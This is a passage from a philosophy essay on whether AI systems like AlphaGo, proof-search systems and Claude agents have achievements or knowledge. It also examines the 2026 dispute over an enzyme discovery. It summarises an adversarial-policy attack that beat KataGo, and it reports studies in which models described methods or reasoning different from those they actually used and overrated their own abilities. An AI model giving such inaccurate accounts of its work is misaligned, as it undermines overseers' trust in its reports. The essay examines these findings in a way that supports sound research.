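Karlan points out that Go was not difficult for AlphaGo in any obvious sense. Such a program can play millions of games in the time a person takes to play tens or hundreds.

Computation is a poor measure of effort, so the enormous amount AlphaGo used for every move does not show that it worked hard, even in its own way. A badly written program that needed ten times as much computation to find the same moves would not have achieved more. Bradford cares about effort because it exercises the will, and AlphaGo did not have to overcome any temptation to stop.

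A better reply is that achievements do not always need effort, and Karlan himself gives an argument for this. He imagines SwamPerlman, a variant of Davidson's Swampman, who comes into existence with a virtuoso's skill three seconds before he has to perform a very difficult violin concerto by Paganini. He plays it flawlessly, and Karlan thinks this is a real achievement even though SwamPerlman has never struggled. The example is not quite decisive, since the performance itself may take great concentration, but Karlan also mentions savants who do great things with little effort. If he is right about them, he can't deny that AlphaGo's win is an achievement just because it came easily.

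Karlan also uses an example from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji to question whether effort always adds value. A brother and sister in Elizabethan England are equally gifted poets. He has every opportunity and writes great poems, while she has to write between household duties and produces weaker ones. It would be strange for a perfectionist to say that her struggle makes up for the difference, because the struggle stopped her from developing her gift.

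Effort seems to matter more for praise than for attribution. We admire people for persisting when they could have given up, and we have no reason to admire AlphaGo for that. If Bradford is right that achievements require effort of this kind, AlphaGo's win was not an achievement. But AlphaGo could still have won through its competence.

### Beliefs and aims

Karlan also doubts that AlphaGo competently causes its successes, because he takes competent causation to be something agents do when they form justified beliefs or respond to reasons. He finds it implausible that AlphaGo has the right kinds of beliefs and desires, though he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not have them.

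This objection depends on Bradford's definition of competence, which Karlan says in a footnote he does not find compelling. He prefers an account based on capacities and dispositions, like Sosa's. AlphaGo's case is much stronger under that account. It had a stable disposition to find winning moves, and it won because it found them.

Even on Bradford's definition, the answer depends on what counts as a belief. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of winning from each position. These estimates were usually good, though they could be wrong, and they guided its choice of moves. Someone who thinks a belief must also be available for reasoning about everything else will say these estimates are not beliefs. By that standard, whatever guides a beaver in building its dam may not be a belief either.

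AlphaGo's play also gives some evidence that it aimed to win rather than to score as many points as possible. When it was ahead, it often made moves that gave up a few points but made the win safer, and its training had rewarded wins regardless of the margin. On Butlin's view, a system can acquire a goal by learning from the consequences of its moves. This leaves open whether AlphaGo cared about winning, but an account of competence does not require it to care.

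### Understanding

AlphaGo could not explain why its moves were good, and it had no concept of a game. But being unable to explain a skill does not mean lacking it, since most experts cannot explain theirs. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) discusses the philosopher Michael Polanyi's point that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. Polanyi also gives the example of a pianist who plays worse when he attends to his fingers.

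The objection has more force if understanding means coping with unusual situations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a strong program that uses methods similar to AlphaGo Zero's. They trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, even though human amateurs could beat that opponent. The opponent won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, such as failing to respond to a threat to a large group of its own stones. Strong human players learned to use the same trick without a computer's help.

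A person who understood what it means to surround a group of stones would be unlikely to keep making that mistake. KataGo therefore has a gap in its grasp of Go that no human of its strength would have. But its wins in ordinary games come from its ability to judge positions, so the gap limits the breadth of its competence but is no reason to credit those wins to someone else.

Chuma and colleagues describe another drawback of success without understanding. In July 2026 mathematicians learned that the Fable AI model had been used to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when functions built from polynomials can be reversed by other polynomials. A short calculation is enough to check the counterexample, but the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that, presented this way, it looked like a miracle. Chuma and colleagues call such results "rootless"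 because people can verify them but find them hard to teach or extend. That may be a loss to mathematics, but it is not a reason to deny that the model helped find the counterexample.

### The makers

DeepMind's engineers deserve credit for building a program that could beat Lee, since they designed AlphaGo, chose its training and supplied its computers. But their credit does not rule out credit for AlphaGo, just as a teacher's credit does not cancel her pupil's, and nobody at DeepMind could have beaten Lee themselves. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, relied more on expertise that people had coded by hand. Its makers therefore had a stronger claim to credit for how it judged particular positions.

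Kieval's point that designers cannot follow what their systems do is not enough to answer this objection. Someone who makes dice cannot predict how they will fall either, and rolling sixes is not an achievement of the dice. AlphaGo differs from the dice because it chose its moves by evaluating the position, and would have chosen others if the stones had been elsewhere.

In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst compares the virtues of some AI systems to those of a knife rather than a knight. A sharp knife cuts well, but we credit the cook with the meal because she decides what to cut. In the match against Lee, the DeepMind researcher Aja Huang placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Huang was a strong amateur player, but AlphaGo chose every move, so he was more like the knife than AlphaGo was.

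Kieval is therefore right that the victory was AlphaGo's own. It was an achievement in the broad sense most virtue epistemologists use, a success that comes about through competence. The victory less clearly meets Bradford's stricter conditions, because nothing in AlphaGo plainly corresponds to an effort of will.

### Achievements without value

Kieval ends with a challenge to Bradford, who explains the value of achievements by the distinctively human capacities they exercise. If AlphaGo's victory was an achievement and AlphaGo lacks those capacities, some achievements may have no value.

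This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because it concerns only the value of achieving something, which Karlan separates from the value of the product. Players can study the records of AlphaGo's games for their beauty and strategy, regardless of who or what played them. Perfectionism also doesn't restrict the value of achieving to humans. Karlan says that if we discovered aliens who exercised a rational will as we do, perfecting our own would be no less valuable for us. A machine with such a will could presumably have valuable achievements too.

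Lee worried about the value of human play. When he retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan thinks humans lose very little of value by losing the top spot. If the universe contained only five Go players, all of them bad, being the best of them would be worth almost nothing. Most of the value is in the play rather than the ranking, just as a fighter jet's greater speed doesn't make Usain Bolt's running less valuable.

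Other philosophers worry that AI will make difficult things too easy to count as achievements. Karlan replies that people with better training usually go on to do harder things, unless they are already near the limit of what humans can do. Computers have dominated chess for more than twenty years, yet the game has become more popular, and grandmasters have learned new openings from the programs.

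Karlan takes more seriously the possibility that AI will displace people from some activities altogether. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists could still learn to do this themselves, and doing so would still be an achievement, but universities paid them because the results were useful and may not pay them to do it as a pastime. Karlan also expects people who already have money and training to benefit most from AI tutors.

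His reassurance works better for games than for science. Grandmasters can choose to play only against other people, but scientists compete to find things that are not yet known. A biologist who discovers an enzyme a month after a machine did may have shown just as much skill, but her discovery won't be new.

### Which grade of knowledge?

Sosa's theory lets us ask more precisely what machines can achieve in inquiry. An apt belief is animal knowledge. A person knows something full well only if her assessment of her chances of success also guides her judgment, as Diana's guides her shooting.

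Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, applies this to a self-driving car. The car has learned to drive from a huge number of traffic situations, its sensors check its own condition, and it can adapt to different roads and weather. Anneborg concludes that its driving is apt and that it has knowledge of the first grade. But a human driver may decide that the roads are too dangerous and walk home, whereas the car would set off whenever a passenger told it to. Anneborg therefore denies that the car is fully apt, and suggests that what it lacks is conscious reflection. He also considers calling the higher grade wisdom instead of knowledge, in which case machines would already have knowledge.

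Whether a system refuses a dangerous journey is a better test of second-order competence than whether it is conscious. Sosa requires that an assessment guide the performance, and Clark's version of Temp showed how someone's brain could do this without her noticing. Companies that run driverless taxis now limit the roads and weather their cars drive in, and the cars can pull over when conditions exceed those limits. If engineers set the limits, much of the assessment is theirs. A car that had used its own near misses to learn when it drives badly could more plausibly be credited with second-order competence.

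Chuma and colleagues consider systems that search for mathematical proofs, in which a trained network proposes steps and an exact checker accepts or rejects the finished proof. They argue that results passed only among such machines reach at most the animal grade of knowledge, because the checker tests the proof but nothing assesses how far to trust the network's choices of which paths to pursue and which to drop. They leave open whether other machines could make that assessment. They also mention a stricter school of virtue epistemology, which requires a desire for the truth and would deny these systems knowledge of any grade.

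AlphaGo's one loss to Lee illustrates their point. AlphaGo had not predicted Lee's 78th move in the fourth game. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, said that AlphaGo made its mistake on the next move, when it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo could estimate its chances, but it had no way to detect that the estimate was unreliable in such a position.

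The argument is less convincing about proofs. The risk that matters for Sosa is the risk of failing in the attempt. A network that drops a promising path may fail to find a proof, but the proofs it does find are no less likely to be correct. Suppose a system announces a theorem only if the checker has accepted the proof. The check then guides its announcement, much as Diana's assessment guides her decision to shoot or lower her bow. Such a system could know full well that the theorem follows from the axioms, if it can know anything. The check does not establish whether the formal statement captures the question people meant to ask.

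Ohlhorst instead classifies possible virtues of machines by domain, norm of excellence and mode. The domain may be moral, epistemic, aesthetic or practical, and the norm may be, for example, truth or the good of a community. The mode is reliabilist if the virtue reliably produces good results, and responsibilist if it involves good motivation. Ohlhorst thinks many existing AI systems have at most reliabilist virtues, and often narrow ones. In his example, IBM's Watson could diagnose cancer from the right kind of scan, but might give an arbitrary diagnosis for a black-and-white photograph of the Teletubbies.

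This classification puts Anneborg's car and Chuma and colleagues' proof systems on the reliabilist side. It also suggests how a machine could improve without becoming a conscious agent. Ohlhorst adopts Sosa's idea of auxiliary virtues, which help other competences work well, and gives the example of a plugin that made ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia. Some of his other judgments are outdated. He wrote when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, and he says that machine-learning models cannot really solve problems, but Chuma and colleagues report that the strongest proof systems now prove open conjectures.

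### Can models tell when they are right?

If full aptness depends on self-assessment, we can test for some of what it requires. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models guess partly because most tests give them no reason not to. A wrong answer scores zero, and so does "I don't know". They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score

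p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a mistake costs three points.

OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent of them, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. It was therefore right about 46 per cent of the time when it answered, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini. If it had declined questions at random, it would have lost about half its correct answers, so it probably had some ability to pick out the questions it would get wrong. But more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, so it still didn't decline often enough.

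In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. Some, but not all, became more realistic after being shown their own failures.

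The models chose which tasks to attempt roughly sensibly given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Suppose success earns a point and failure loses one. If a model estimates its chance of success at 70 per cent, its expected gain from trying is 0.4 points. If its real chance is 40 per cent, it will lose 0.2 points on average. Such a model's self-assessment guides its choices, as Sosa requires, but is not good enough to make its successes fully apt.

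Models' explanations of their own work are another source of doubt. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model's explanation of its arithmetic gave the method taught in schools, but researchers who traced its internal processes found that it had used another. They also cite work from 2026 in which a model's written reasoning could describe a different method from the one that produced its answer. A model's confident account of its method is therefore weak evidence that it used that method. Models may still judge their chances of success accurately, just as the chicken sexer could know how often she is right without knowing how she does it.

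### The enzyme dispute

The question of whether a machine had achieved something became practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's Claude agents had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme system involves reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA.

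Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, describes a search in which about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern in the raw DNA near one of these enzymes in a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool.

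Scientists already knew about the enzyme. Anthropic claims that the arrangement of the enzyme, the repeats and a partner gene, which it named ART, is new. Nobody yet knows what ART does, and the work has not been peer-reviewed.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers them. His group had used Claude for three years, and he had shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the system. He says the group also identified the repeats more than a year ago, partly by analysing public data from a 2022 experiment that Claude later used. He says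 they told Claude about that too.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work on the enzyme system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. It also claimed that people only gave the initial instructions and carried out the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

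Mestre has since become more cautious about how Anthropic might have reached the same result. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work, and now thinks it more plausible that its scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* also notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished research.

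Mestre's claim to have been first looks strong. The New York Times, whose article the Irish Times carried, reviewed messages and figures documenting his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field had known about these systems for years. But Claude could have found the system for itself without being first, and independent discoverers can share credit, as Newton and Leibniz do for calculus.

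The best evidence that Claude made the discovery itself comes from Anthropic's own paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. They report that the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also link this behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude could recognise the pattern, but weaker evidence about why it considered the pattern important, since a model that had absorbed Mestre's findings might also have pointed to the repeats.

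It is also unclear how much the scientists directed the search. They chose the family of enzymes and gave the agents five examples, but did not publish the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, wrote on his lab's website that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists, according to Scripps News. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data.

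Publishing the prompts, the five examples and the complete transcripts would show most of what the scientists contributed. The transcripts should include any earlier runs, because a search that succeeded after twenty revised prompts would owe more to the people revising them. An independent auditor could search Claude's training data for Mestre's drafts and other descriptions of the system. Anthropic's denial covers user transcripts, but information could also have reached Claude through the patent filing or other researchers' writing. The filing may contain little about the repeats, since Mestre's account suggests that his group recognised them later.

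Researchers could also scramble the DNA repeats beside the ART enzyme and plant similar repeats beside enzymes that nobody has connected with them. If fresh agents reported the planted repeats and ignored the scrambled ones, they would be responding to the DNA they were given. If they still picked out the ART enzyme without its repeats, they would probably be relying on something they had learned elsewhere. It would be better still to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first shared his results, though an older model might fail only because it was less capable.

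If the audit found Mestre's results in the training data and the agents kept returning to the enzyme without its repeats, the discovery would be his, and Claude would have done little more than pass it on. If the prompts steered the agents towards repeats near the enzymes, Anthropic's scientists would deserve much of the credit for the idea, and Claude would deserve credit for the search. If neither is true, Claude found the system through its own competence, some time after the group in Copenhagen had found it.
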